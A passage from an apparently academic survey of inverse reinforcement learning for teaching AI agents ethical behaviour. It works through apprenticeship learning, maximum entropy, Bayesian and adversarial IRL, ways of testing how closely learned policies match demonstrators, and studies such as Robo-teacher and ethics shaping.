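The original algorithm outputs the whole set of policies it finds along the way. After two updates in the rescue, that set consists of leaving, returning as promised, and saving the strangers. When the max-margin version stops, for any weights of length at most 1, at least one policy in the set is at most ε worse than the demonstrator.

In the first of two ways Abbeel and Ng suggested to use the set, a person looks through the policies and picks one that performs acceptably. With k features, a selection of at most k + 1 policies is always good enough, so this need not take long. But somebody other than the demonstrator then makes the final choice. In the rescue, a designer who disapproves of breaking promises could pick the policy that keeps them, and the demonstrator's divided record would have no effect.

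The other way is automatic, with the agent computing the mixture of policies in the set that comes closest to the demonstrator's feature expectations. In the rescue example, this mixture gives each rescue a weight of exactly one half and leaving a weight of zero, even though the running mixture after two updates still gave leaving 10 per cent. This step again needs quadratic programming, which is why Zahavy and colleagues track the mixture as they go.

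A mixture can also be turned into a single stochastic policy that chooses at random in each state and has the same feature expectations. Its probability of taking an action in a state depends on how often each policy in the mixture takes that action there, weighted by that policy's share. In the rescue, which involves only one choice, the mixture and the stochastic policy are identical. Over a longer episode, they can behave quite differently even though their feature expectations match. A mixture of an honest policy and a dishonest one is honest or dishonest for the whole episode, while the stochastic policy may tell the truth in one room and lie in the next.

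### Why the last weights are not the demonstrator's values

Each weight in the algorithm is the difference between the demonstrator's feature expectation and that of the agent's current mixture of policies, so the weights depend on the agent's starting policy and its progress. They are all zero when the match is exact. In the table, the weight on keeping promises goes from 0.50 to −0.32 and then to 0.07, though the demonstrator never changed. The negative value means only that the first update produced more promise-keeping than the demonstrator showed.

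Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes the weights in the max-margin version as a classifier that separates the demonstrator from every policy found so far. The next policy is trained to be classified as the demonstrator. Abbeel and Ng state that their method need not recover the true reward, and that its guarantee depends only on matching the feature expectations. The reward would remain ambiguous even if the match were perfect.

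The difference matters when someone uses the weights in a new situation. The demonstrator with weights (0.6, 0.3, 0) saves three strangers but would keep the promise if there were only two. After one update, the agent has weights (1, 0, −1) and matches the first choice exactly. With these weights, it would still choose the strangers if there were only two, by 0.67 to 0.33. The weights also penalise an undamaged robot, so the agent would go through the fire even if there were a safe route to the strangers. The algorithm's guarantee covers only the decision problem in which the agent matched the demonstrator, although handling new cases is meant to be IRL's advantage over cloning.

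### How many updates and demonstrations

Abbeel and Ng proved that both versions of their algorithm stop after at most

n = O( k / ((1 − γ)²ε²) · log( k / ((1 − γ)ε) ) )

updates, where k is the number of features and O means "up to a constant factor". The proof assumes that every feature lies between 0 and 1 and that the agent can find the best policy for any weights it tries. It also takes the demonstrator's feature expectations as known exactly. The agent needs to know the chances of moving between states, or have a simulator, to compute its own.

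The bound does not depend on the number of states, although a larger problem makes each update slower. It is also very loose. For three features, a single step and an ε of 0.1, it is about 1,700 updates, while the rescue example needed only six. Zahavy and colleagues removed the logarithm from the bound and showed that, with away steps, the number of updates grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε. The speed of that version depends on the shape of the set of achievable feature expectations, which is hard to work out in advance.

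A second theorem covers the realistic case, where the agent has only an estimate from m recorded episodes. With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent's final policy is worth at least as much as the demonstrator's, less ε, if

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ)

This theorem also assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of the features, that the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1, and that the episodes are independent samples of one unchanging policy. In the rescue, with ε at 0.1 and a 5 per cent chance of failure, the formula requires about 2,900 fires. With a discount factor of 0.9, it would require a hundred times as many.

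These numbers are sufficient but not necessary. The proof allows half of ε for sampling error. For the demonstrator who does each rescue half the time, a direct calculation shows that about 560 fires would keep the error within that half. But nobody has recorded one person facing the same grave dilemma 560 times, and a person who faced it that often might well change their policy along the way. Researchers who want to learn from real people therefore need to use dilemmas that participants can repeat quickly or pool the records of many people.

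In simulation, much less data was enough. Abbeel and Ng used a grid of 128 by 128 squares divided into 64 regions. Each region had its own feature, and a few regions carried a reward. Their algorithm approached the expert's performance with a few recorded episodes. A program that copied the expert's action in every state it had seen, and acted at random elsewhere, needed far more episodes. The comparison favoured their algorithm because its features matched the true reward perfectly and the simulated expert never made a mistake.

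### Good and bad drivers

Abbeel and Ng also tested the method on human demonstrations, for which one of them drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles on a highway where every other car was slower. The driver put avoiding collisions first and preferred the right-hand lane in the "nice" style, and tried to hit as many cars as possible in the "nasty" style. The features recorded the car's lane and its distance from the nearest car in that lane. For each style, Abbeel and Ng ran 30 updates, inspected the resulting policies and picked one.

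The researchers judged that the algorithm reproduced the demonstrated driving style in every case. The nice demonstrator never collided, and the learned policy was in collision 0.01 per cent of the time. The nasty demonstrator was in collision 11.7 per cent of the time, and the learned policy 13.3 per cent. Lane choice matched less closely, with the nasty demonstrator spending 47 per cent of the time in the middle lane and the learned policy 32 per cent. There was no true reward to score the policies against, and the researchers who judged the resemblance had also designed the algorithm and driven the demonstrations.

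The weights mostly looked sensible, with a penalty for collisions in the nice style and a reward for them in the nasty one. In a fifth style, the driver stayed in the middle lane and ignored other cars, crashing into any in the way. The weights learned from this driver included a small reward for collisions, although the driver was supposed to be indifferent to them.

The algorithm reproduced the nasty driver about as well as the nice one, so the result depends entirely on the choice of demonstrator.

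### Doing better than the demonstrator

Syed and Schapire wanted to loosen this dependence. They noted that Abbeel and Ng's bound is two-sided, so the learner performs about as well as the demonstrator even when the demonstrator performs badly. Their alternative also uses knowledge of whether each feature is good or bad.

They set the problem up as a game between two players. The learner chooses a mixture of policies ψ, and an opponent chooses the weights that make the learner look worst compared with the demonstrator. The opponent's weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1, so every feature has to count in its known direction. The learner tries to achieve

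v\* = max over ψ of min over w of [w · μ(ψ) − w · μ_E]

This number is never negative, because the learner can always do at least as well as the demonstrator. When it is positive, the learner does better than the demonstrator whatever the true weights are.

To solve the game, the algorithm starts with equal weights on all features. In each round it finds the best policy for the current weights, then shifts weight towards the features on which that policy does worst relative to the demonstrator. At the end it mixes the policies from all rounds equally. The number of rounds it needs grows with the logarithm of the number of features, more slowly than in Abbeel and Ng's bound.

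A demonstrator in the burning building might panic and leave in one fire out of five, and otherwise divide the rescues equally. The projection method would reproduce the panic. If the designer decides that damage to the robot does not matter and drops that feature, the demonstrator's feature expectations are (0.53, 0.4). In the game, the learner's best mixture saves the strangers 48 per cent of the time and keeps the promise 52 per cent of the time, which gives feature expectations of (0.65, 0.52). This mixture never leaves the building and scores 0.12 higher than the demonstrator on both features.

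That improvement depends on the designer's decision to drop the damage feature. If the designer had kept it and marked an undamaged robot as good, v\* would be zero, because no mixture of the three policies can improve one feature without giving up some of another. The demonstrator might have left for a reason, such as valuing the robot. Nothing in the algorithm distinguishes a mistake from a value missing from its features, so the "improvement" would then override the person it was meant to learn from.

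Syed and Schapire compared the two methods in a driving simulator with features for speed, collisions and leaving the road. One demonstrator drove fast and did not care about collisions, hitting other cars 1.1 times a second. The projection method learned a policy with the same collision rate, while Syed and Schapire's method learned one that was equally fast but had 0.5 collisions a second. Another demonstrator drove slowly, tried to hit cars and went off the road. The projection method learned to do the same, but Syed and Schapire's method learned to drive at medium speed with no collisions and stay on the road.

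They also ran their algorithm without a demonstrator and reported the same results as with the bad driver: medium speed, no collisions and no driving off the road. The good behaviour in the bad-driver test therefore seems to have come mostly or entirely from the designers' judgement about which features were good.

In ethics, people often disagree about that judgement. Noothigattu and colleagues object that some people may count a feature as good and others as bad, which undermines the algorithm's guarantee. A designer who is unsure can include both the feature and its negative, as Syed and Schapire suggest. But doing this for every feature forces v\* to zero, and the learner goes back to copying the demonstrator.

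## Learning from demonstrators who are not consistent

Apprenticeship learning can reproduce a person's average results, but it does not explain why they choose differently on different days. According to The Gradient, Ng and Russell listed imperfect behaviour as an open problem in 2000.

Suppose a third demonstrator, Clara, has faced the burning building a hundred times. She kept the promise 70 times, saved the three strangers 28 times and left immediately twice. If she always did what was best by one fixed reward function, all three choices must have had equal rewards. Only weights of (1, 2/3, 1) and their multiples, including zero, make the rewards equal, and none of these explains why she kept the promise 35 times as often as she left. Gammelli and colleagues point out that the max-margin method may return weights of zero when the demonstrator is imperfect.

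### Why Clara's choices vary

In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) compare how economists and machine-learning researchers explain this kind of variation. Economists usually assume that Clara always does what is best, but can see things the record leaves out. Perhaps the stairs were about to collapse in the two fires she left. Some IRL methods treat her less common choices as mistakes. Others assume that she values some randomness for its own sake. Rawat and Rust doubt this because they see no clear reason why people should care how random their own policy is.

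For a single choice like Clara's, all three explanations can lead to the same formula, in which the probability of an action grows exponentially with its reward. The economists' explanation does so only if the unseen factors follow a particular distribution. Her percentages therefore can't show which explanation is right, but what a robot should do in her place depends on the answer. The robot should never leave if she left by mistake, and should leave only when the stairs are about to collapse if that was her reason, so leaving at random in 2 per cent of fires would be wrong in both cases.

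The formula also treats mistakes as random, so it would count an error that always runs in the same direction as a preference.

### The least committed distribution

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) introduced the best-known way to learn from someone like Clara. The method keeps Abbeel and Ng's requirement that the learner match the demonstrator's feature expectations. But many patterns of behaviour can meet that requirement, and Abbeel and Ng had no rule for choosing among them.

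For example, a demonstrator might answer two questions in every episode and tell the truth half the time on each. She could be truthful in both answers or in neither, with equal probability, or all four combinations of truth and lie could be equally likely. Both distributions have the same feature expectations. Ziebart and colleagues choose the distribution with the highest entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. Here they would choose the second, which has an entropy of log 4 = 1.39, compared with log 2 = 0.69 for the first. Choosing the first would mean assuming that her two answers are correlated, and nothing in the feature expectations supports that.

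Let ζ be a complete course of action, P(ζ) its probability and f(ζ) its discounted feature totals. The problem is to maximise

−Σ P(ζ) log P(ζ)

subject to Σ P(ζ) f(ζ) = μ_E and Σ P(ζ) = 1. The standard method is to attach a multiplier to each constraint, w for the features and λ for the total probability, and set the derivative with respect to each P(ζ) to zero:

−log P(ζ) − 1 + w · f(ζ) + λ = 0

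Solving for P(ζ) gives the exponential form

P(ζ) = exp(w · f(ζ)) / Z(w), where Z(w) = Σ exp(w · f(ζ))

The multipliers w are reward weights, and w · f(ζ) is the total reward for the course of action ζ. Two courses with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra point of reward makes a course about 2.7 times as likely.

To find the weights, the agent maximises the average log-probability of the recorded courses of action:

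L(w) = w · μ_E − log Z(w)

The derivative of log Z(w) is the average of f(ζ) under the learner's current distribution, which is the learner's own feature expectations μ(w). The gradient is therefore

∇L(w) = μ_E − μ(w)

The agent repeatedly moves the weights a small step in this direction. When each action has only one possible outcome, L has no false peaks, so the steps lead to the best fit. The difference only sets the change to the weights, so at an exact match, where the difference is zero, the weights stop changing and keep their values. In the projection method the weights are the difference itself, so they vanish at an exact match.

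### Clara's weights

Clara's feature expectations are (0.513, 0.70, 0.02). An agent that starts with zero weights makes each choice a third of the time, so its feature expectations are (0.444, 0.333, 0.333). The first gradient is the difference, (0.07, 0.37, −0.31), so the agent raises the weight on promises and lowers the weight on staying undamaged.

With only three choices, we can also solve for the weights directly. We set the third weight to 0, so that leaving has a reward of 0. Clara saved the strangers 14 times as often as she left, so the reward for saving them is log 14 = 2.64, which is also the first weight. She kept the promise 35 times as often as she left, so the reward for returning is log 35 = 3.56. A third of the first weight accounts for 0.88 of that, so the second weight, for the promise, is 2.68. We check the weights (2.64, 2.68, 0) in the table.

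| Choice | Reward | exp(reward) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save the three strangers | 2.64 | 14.0 | 28% |
| Return as promised | 0.88 + 2.68 = 3.56 | 35.2 | 70% |
| Leave at once | 0 | 1.0 | 2% |

Only one distribution over these three choices has Clara's feature expectations, so the entropy rule does not affect which distribution is chosen. It only provides weights that explain the proportions.

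Setting the third weight to 0 was a convention, and it affects what the agent does in other situations. Weights of (0, 0.92, −2.64) produce the same three percentages but give the strangers no value. With only two strangers, the agent would keep the promise 84 per cent of the time under the first set of weights and still 70 per cent under the second. Clara's choices in the hundred fires don't show which set is right.

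The size of the weights also reflects both how much a person cares and how rarely they slip. Doubling the weights to (5.28, 5.35, 0) does not change the order of the choices, but the agent then keeps the promise 86 per cent of the time and leaves in fewer than one fire in a thousand. Someone who cares deeply but panics easily may get the same small weights as someone who is nearly indifferent.

The designer must still decide how the robot should use the weights. The robot can choose at random with Clara's probabilities, and abandon everyone in one fire out of fifty. Or it can always take the action with the highest reward, and keep the promise every time, unlike Clara.

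### When outcomes are random

The derivation assumes that the person controls which course of action occurs. In the flood, Ben can head for the far roof but can't make the channel stay open. For such cases, Ziebart and colleagues multiplied the exponential form by the probability of each random outcome. They described this as an approximation that works if chance has little effect on behaviour.

When outcomes depend on chance, the approximation treats people as risk-seeking. Suppose each person saved is worth 1 point, there is no discounting, and the boat reaches the far roof three times in ten. The near roof gets a score of e¹ = 2.72. The far roof gets 0.3 × e³ + 0.7 × e⁰ = 6.73, so the model gives Ben a 71 per cent chance of choosing it, although it saves fewer people on average. This happens because the approximation applies the exponential before averaging, which gives the lucky outcome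 too much weight.

Ziebart and others published a correction in 2010, called maximum causal entropy. It counts only the randomness in the person's choices, and averages over chance first:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)]

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a)

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

Here Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s, V(s) is the value of being in that state, s′ is the next state, and the sum is over the available actions. The far roof is now worth 0.9 points and gets a score of e^0.9 = 2.46, so Ben chooses it slightly less than half the time. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, recommend this version whenever outcomes are random. When outcomes are not random, as in the burning building, the two versions give the same results.

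### A test on taxi drivers

Ziebart and colleagues tested the original method on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, using twelve weeks of GPS records. They described each route with 22 features, such as miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns, and learned a single reward function for all the drivers. They then predicted the routes of 7,403 held-out trips from their start and end points.

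| Method | Route distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Action-based model | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Maximum margin planning is related to the max-margin method but tolerates some imperfect behaviour, and the action-based model is used in Bayesian IRL. Maximum entropy did best on both measures, but assuming that drivers take the fastest route came within seven percentage points of it on distance. The maximum entropy model correctly predicted nearly 80 per cent of the distance, but closely matched only about half of the trips. Rawat and Rust report the distance figure as the share of paths predicted correctly.

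The advantage was larger on a third measure, the average probability (a geometric mean) that each model gave to the routes drivers took. Maximum entropy's average was almost three times that of the action-based model. This measure matters more for someone like Clara, because the aim is to predict how often she makes each choice as well as which one she makes most often.

The test involved choosing roads, not resolving moral dilemmas, and it predates the deep and adversarial methods. Rawat and Rust describe a much larger 2024 study that used IRL to learn route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the maximum-entropy approach to payment fraud.

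### Bayesian IRL

If Clara's record covered only ten fires, the chance that it would contain no cases of leaving is 0.98¹⁰, or 82 per cent. The exponential form never gives an available action zero probability, so no finite weights can match a record with no cases of leaving, and the algorithm would keep lowering the reward for leaving relative to the other actions. Engineers usually prevent this with a penalty on large weights, which then determines how often the robot leaves. Because every available action has some probability, the model can represent a person who would never leave only if leaving is removed from the list of actions.

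Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir proposed in 2007, handles short records differently. It starts with a prior, a probability for each possible reward function before any evidence, and updates it after each demonstration:

P(R | demonstrations) ∝ P(demonstrations | R) × P(R)

Suppose the agent considers only the two earlier sets of weights, (0.6, 0.3, 0) for the person who prefers to save the strangers and (0.6, 0.8, 0) for the promise keeper, and gives them equal probability. Under the exponential formula, the first person returns in 37 per cent of fires and the second in 49 per cent. After the agent sees one return, the probability that the demonstrator is the promise keeper rises from 50 to 57 per cent. After seven returns and three rescues of the strangers, it is about 80 per cent, and the remaining 20 per cent chance of being wrong gives the agent a reason to ask before it acts.

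The method requires a lot of computation because the agent has to solve the decision problem again for each reward function it considers. Gleave and Toyer wrote in 2022 that researchers had demonstrated it only in fairly simple settings, such as small problems with a finite list of states. Some applications keep only the most probable reward function, as *Modeling Behavioral Preferences of Cyber Adversaries Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does. This is easier but discards the information about how uncertain the agent should be.

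Ziebart and colleagues also objected that the usual Bayesian model assigns probabilities one action at a time, so routes of equal value can get different probabilities depending on where the road forks. In their example, three equally good routes get 50, 25 and 25 per cent, while maximum entropy gives each a third.

For moral choices, the Bayesian model may be better. Suppose the strangers' room has two identical doors. With Clara's weights, the maximum-entropy model counts them as two separate courses of action, so the share of fires in which the agent saves the strangers rises from 28 to 44 per cent, even though a second door is no reason to break a promise. In the action-based Bayesian model, the agent chooses a room and then a door, so the share stays at 28 per cent. A designer can fix the maximum-entropy version by treating the doors as one option, but only after noticing the problem.

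### Deep maximum-entropy IRL

Wulfmeier, Ondruska and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the weighted sum of features with a neural network. The gradient keeps its form:

∇L = E_demonstrator[Σ γᵗ∇r(sₜ)] − E_learner[Σ γᵗ∇r(sₜ)]

where r is the network's reward and ∇r shows how it changes with the network's parameters. For a weighted sum, ∇r is just the list of features, which gives the earlier formula.

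A network can represent values that a weighted sum can't, such as a third life counting for less than the first, or a promise that matters only when few lives are at stake. It would not improve the fit to Clara's choices in the hundred fires, because the linear weights already match them exactly. To learn such values, the agent would need to see her choose in fires with different numbers of strangers.

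Gleave and Toyer note that the method was originally justified because it matches the feature expectations while assuming as little else as possible. They add that this justification doesn't hold for a non-linear reward, although the method seems to work well in practice. The designer also no longer has a short list of weights to inspect. Researchers later used this method on the onion-sharing game.

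### Adversarial IRL

The methods described so far must work out how the learner would behave under each new reward function, which is slow in large problems. Adversarial methods avoid much of that calculation by training two networks against each other. The discriminator learns to tell the demonstrator's actions from the learner's, and the learner's policy receives more reward the more its actions look like the demonstrator's.

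If the learner starts by making each of Clara's three choices a third of the time, the best possible discriminator assigns a probability of 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.33) = 0.68 that a return came from Clara. The probability is 0.46 for saving the strangers and 0.06 for leaving. The learner therefore returns more often and leaves less often. Training ends when the discriminator's best estimate is 0.5 for every choice.

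An early version called GAIL produces a policy, but its reward is tied to the environment in which it was trained. Adversarial IRL, or AIRL, splits the discriminator's score into two parts so that one can serve as a portable reward:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s, a) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Here g is the reward the designer keeps, and h absorbs effects that depend on the environment. The method needs only samples of behaviour, not the probabilities of moving between states, and it has worked in simulated robot control and some Atari games. MORAL, a method for combining the preferences of demonstrators who disagree, uses AIRL to learn a reward from each of them.

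According to Gleave and Toyer, many of AIRL's key results hold only when the outcome of each action is certain, so the results would apply to the burning building but not the flood. They also warn about episodes that end at different times. Many programs implicitly give the agent zero reward after an episode ends, and some network designs make every reward before then positive. A rescue robot trained that way would get more reward by staying in the building than by finishing the rescue, no matter what Clara had done. Gleave and Toyer recommend fixed-length episodes for comparing methods.

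Adversarial methods also differ in how they treat rare choices, which matters when the learner can't match the demonstrator exactly. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) lists the measure of mismatch each one uses. AIRL uses the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, which heavily penalises a learner for doing things the demonstrator never does. A related method, FAIRL, uses the forward version, which heavily penalises the learner for never doing something the demonstrator sometimes does. A robot that copied Clara except that it never left the building would score 0.02 on AIRL's measure, where zero is a perfect match, but infinity on FAIRL's.

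## How closely learned policies reproduce exemplars' choices

Two measures of mismatch can give very different results for the same robot, so researchers who report that a policy has "converged" need to explain what they measured. The term has at least four meanings, and a policy can converge in one sense but not in another.

### Four kinds of convergence

Convergence can mean only that the algorithm has stopped improving. The engineer tracks a quantity such as the gap in feature expectations or the total reward, and ends training when it levels off, but this doesn't show that the policy resembles the demonstrator. Ben's record has five trips to the far roof, only one of them successful. The projection method settles on a mixture of policies whose feature expectations stay 0.76 away from that record, however long it runs.

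Closeness can also mean that the learned policy's feature expectations agree with the demonstrator's. The engineer runs the policy many times, averages the feature totals and computes the distance between the two sets of averages. Abbeel and Ng proved that a small distance guarantees a similar value, but it does not guarantee similar choices. For example, the person who keeps only solemn promises and the person who tosses a coin have identical averages. Conversely, a clone that always heads for the far roof copies all five of Ben's choices. Yet its feature expectations are 0.81 away from his record, further than the mixture's, because the clone gets through half the time on average and Ben was unlucky.

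In a third sense, a policy converges when the agent makes the same choice as the demonstrator. The usual measure is the share of episodes in which the two take the same action.

Finally, a tester can check whether the agent still chooses as the demonstrator would after the scenario changes. The tester alters something, such as the number of strangers in the building, and runs the agent without retraining it. *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (2023), for example, took a reward function learned from people in one layout of an online game and tested it in six other layouts. The tester also needs to know what the demonstrator would do in the new scenario, which usually means asking the demonstrator to act in it. Otherwise, a high score may show only that the agent did what the tester expected.

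### Scoring a demonstrator who varies

Counting matching choices works well for someone who always does the same thing, but when a person's choices vary, it can give a higher score to a robot that has lost all of that variation. Clara keeps the promise in 70 per cent of fires, saves the strangers in 28 per cent and leaves in 2 per cent. A robot that always keeps the promise matches her 70 per cent of the time. A robot that chooses at random in exactly her proportions matches her only 57 per cent of the time (0.70² + 0.28² + 0.02²), because it often keeps the promise in fires where she saved the strangers, and vice versa.

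Two other measures correct for this. One is the difference in proportions, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of percentages. The other, which Ziebart and colleagues used for taxi routes, is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the policy gives to the exemplar's choices.

| Policy | Fires matched | Difference in proportions | Average probability of her choices |
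|---|---|---|---|
| Always keeps the promise | 70% | 30% | 0 |
| Never leaves, otherwise like Clara | 58% | 2% | 0 |
| Clara's exact proportions | 57% | 0% | 0.50 |

Each measure orders or spaces the policies differently. The average probability is zero for any policy that rules out something Clara did even once. A tester who cares about grave but rare acts may want this, but one who thinks Clara left by mistake would not.

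If the record includes whatever Clara was responding to, such as the condition of the stairs, a good policy can match her choices in far more than 70 per cent of fires. A low score may therefore mean that the designer left something out of the record rather than that the algorithm learned badly.

### A fair test

A fair test needs at least two demonstrators who choose differently in the same dilemma, and a separate policy for each choice. With only one demonstrator, the agent might score well because it would have made that choice anyway. With one policy trained on all the demonstrators' records, a good average score could hide that the agent never makes one of the choices.

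The tester sets aside some of each person's episodes before training and scores the policy only on those. The episodes should be kept whole because steps within an episode are often very similar. The tester also needs a fixed rule for choosing the final policy. Picking one by hand, as Abbeel and Ng did for each driving style, would give the agent help it would not have elsewhere.

With only 20 held-out choices, a policy that matches 18 could plausibly have a true match rate anywhere from 70 to 97 per cent. Testing rare choices takes far more data. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing Clara leave at least once, a tester would have to hold out about 150 fires, more than her whole record.

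The demonstrator's own consistency also limits how closely an agent can match her choices. Two batches of fifty fires from Clara would typically have feature expectations about 0.11 apart by chance, so an agent trained on one batch can't be expected to come much closer than that to the other.

The results of many algorithms also depend on random numbers or on the starting point, so the tester should repeat the training and report how much the results vary. For example, suppose the demonstrator in the burning building always keeps the promise. If the projection method starts from the policy of leaving, its weights after the first comparison are (1/3, 1, −1), as before. If it starts from saving the strangers, they are (−2/3, 1, 0). Both runs then match the demonstrator exactly. But in another fire, with one person to save and no promise, the agent from the first run goes in, while the agent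 from the second leaves the person behind because its weight on saving people is negative.

The test also needs a behavioural cloning baseline trained on the same records, because only that comparison can show whether the extra work of inferring a reward brought any benefit. A random policy is a useful baseline too, since MoralityGym's random player scored 0.955 in one scenario.

The table below scores every learned policy against two demonstrators from earlier, the "saver", with weights (0.6, 0.3, 0), and the "promise keeper", with weights (0.6, 0.8, 0). Each IRL policy comes from the projection method, starting from the policy of leaving. One of the two changed fires has only two strangers, and in the other the strangers' room is empty. The scores are calculations from the running example, not experimental results.

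| Policy | Original fire, matches saver | Original fire, matches promise keeper | Changed fires, matches saver | Changed fires, matches promise keeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRL from saver | Yes | No | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| IRL from promise keeper | No | Yes | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Clone of saver | Yes | No | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Clone of promise keeper | No | Yes | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

In the original fire, each policy matches only the choices of the person it learned from, and inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) does no better than behavioral cloning. In the changed fires, IRL does better than cloning for the saver, because the clone runs to an empty room. IRL still fails with two strangers, because it learned a weight of zero for promises.

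The policy learned from the promise keeper matches the saver best in the changed fires. This is a fault in the test, because the saver and the promise keeper both return to the one person in both changed fires, so any policy that always returns gets a perfect score. A better test would add a fire with four strangers, where the saver and the promise keeper would disagree again.

Tests with simulated demonstrators should also include some demonstrators that don't fit the learner's assumptions. In *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018) compared IRL with their own method for inferring norms. Some of their demonstrators maximised a reward, as IRL assumes. Others followed norms written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events.

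### Robo-teacher

Mabaso's thesis contains no test of this kind and no recorded demonstrations. Instead, Mabaso calculated what Robo-teacher should do under assumed rewards and probabilities.

In the scenario, Robo-teacher spends so much time on one disruptive pupil in a mathematics class that the other pupils lose out. Mabaso based the scenario on published case studies in classroom ethics. The pupil can be in any of five moods, from disruptive to happy, and the robot can reprimand, observe or encourage. The robot's sensors recognise a disruptive pupil three times out of four and otherwise register the pupil as angry.

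The model needs 75 probabilities to describe how the pupil's mood changes. For example, a reprimand leaves a disruptive pupil disruptive with probability 0.4. Mabaso assumed these numbers, and suggested that a designer could get them by asking exemplary teachers, for example, how likely a pupil is to stay disruptive after a reprimand. The teachers' answers would not be demonstrations either, because they would describe how pupils react, not what the teachers choose to do.

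With the hand-set rewards and a discount factor of 0.95, a standard program converged on the best policy after more than 300 iterations, in about 19 seconds on a 2014 laptop. Mabaso had made convergence easier by assuming that the robot always recognises a happy pupil, and explains in a note that this was the assumption's purpose.

The thesis gives no way to check the other three kinds of convergence, because there is no demonstrator to compare the robot with. The published policy reprimands a disruptive pupil and repeats the reprimand for as long as the pupil still seems disruptive or angry. By the thesis's probabilities, the robot gives at least four reprimands in a row in about a third of cases, although Mabaso writes that the penalties for a disruptive or angry pupil keep it from getting stuck in a cycle of reprimanding and observing. An exemplary teacher might try something else by the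 fourth reprimand, so a comparison could be worthwhile.

Mabaso proposed IRL as a later improvement that would remove the need to set rewards by hand. The thesis also recommends collecting enough data for the robot to learn general moral values rather than just replicate one or a few exemplars. This aim differs from reproducing each person's choice, so a robot that achieved it might not match any individual teacher in a table like the one above.

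### Ethics shaping

Two older experiments trained agents on demonstrations, but programs generated those demonstrations. In *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Wu and Lin (2018) chose not to use IRL. They argued that it needs many records of people doing the exact task, which are expensive to collect and may come from only a few people. Records of ordinary behaviour are easier to get. Wu and Lin assumed that most people behave ethically whatever they are doing, so an agent could learn its task from a reward and ethical behaviour from these records.

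Their method, ethics shaping, adds a correction H to the task reward for taking action a in state s:

- H(s, a) = −cₙD if the agent takes the action more often than people do, and people almost never take it;
- H(s, a) = +cₚD if the agent takes it less often than people do, and people usually take it;
- H(s, a) = 0 otherwise.

The designer chooses cₙ and cₚ. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the agent's policy and the human policy, which is the sum over actions of P_agent log(P_agent / P_human). Suppose a robot can step over a baby or walk around it, and people step over the baby 1 per cent of the time. D is 1.61 if the robot steps over the baby half the time and 0.14 if it does so 10 per cent of the time. Once the robot matches people, D is 0 and the penalty disappears.

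The method exaggerates majorities. Wu and Lin set the confidence in human data at 0.95, so in their formula each extra record of one action over another multiplies its odds by 0.95/0.05 = 19. If six of ten drivers swerve left and four swerve right, the "human policy" swerves left 99.7 per cent of the time. This does little harm when nearly everyone agrees, as they do about not stepping on babies. But when people are divided over a dilemma, the agent would learn that almost everybody makes the majority's choice.

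In the first experiment, Grab a Milk, a robot crosses a room of ten by ten squares to fetch milk. It gains 20 points for reaching the milk and loses 1 for each other step. There are 16 babies in the room, five of them crying. The robot should comfort the crying babies and avoid the quiet ones, but the task reward doesn't account for either. The milk is 18 steps away by any of 48,620 equally short routes, so the robot has many chances to find one that treats the babies better. Programs stood in for the human demonstrators. They wandered at random, but avoided quiet babies and comforted crying ones next to them, each with probability 0.95.

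The other two experiments used a simulated highway. The agent lost 20 points for a collision and gained 0.5 for driving straight. In Driving and Avoiding, injured cats lay in some lanes, and the programmed drivers prioritized avoiding the cats over avoiding other cars. In Driving and Rescuing, elderly people with dementia were trapped in the traffic, and the car could pick them up by driving through their position.

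Wu and Lin compared ethics shaping with SARSA, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, trained on the task reward alone. They averaged the driving results over 150 runs and the baby counts over 1,000. The shaped agents stepped on fewer quiet babies, comforted more crying ones, hit fewer cats and rescued more elderly people. In both driving tasks, they had about as many collisions as the unshaped agents. In Driving and Rescuing, they earned slightly less reward, which Wu and Lin attributed to the lane changes needed to reach people.

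The baseline received no reward or penalty for how it treated the babies, cats or elderly people, so the comparison shows that the extra data helped, but not that ethics shaping uses the data better than IRL or cloning would. Wu and Lin also reported each method's best performance across several settings, and ethics shaping had two more settings to adjust.

Wu and Lin's graphs suggest that learning settled at about the same rate with shaping as without it. The agent comforted more babies on average than the demonstrators did, which Wu and Lin count as a success. The demonstrators were wandering programs that helped only babies already within reach, while the agent planned a route past as many as it could. This made the agent kinder than the demonstrators but less faithful to their behaviour, and someone who helps whoever is nearby may not think that people have a duty to seek out others to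 help.

Wu and Lin showed that an agent can learn ethical behaviour from people whose goals differ from its own, but they did not measure how often the agent and the demonstrators chose the same action in the same state. In Grab a Milk, the state is only the robot's position, so if a quiet baby crawled to another square, the robot would still avoid the old square and could step on the baby in the new one.

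### Norms that depend on context

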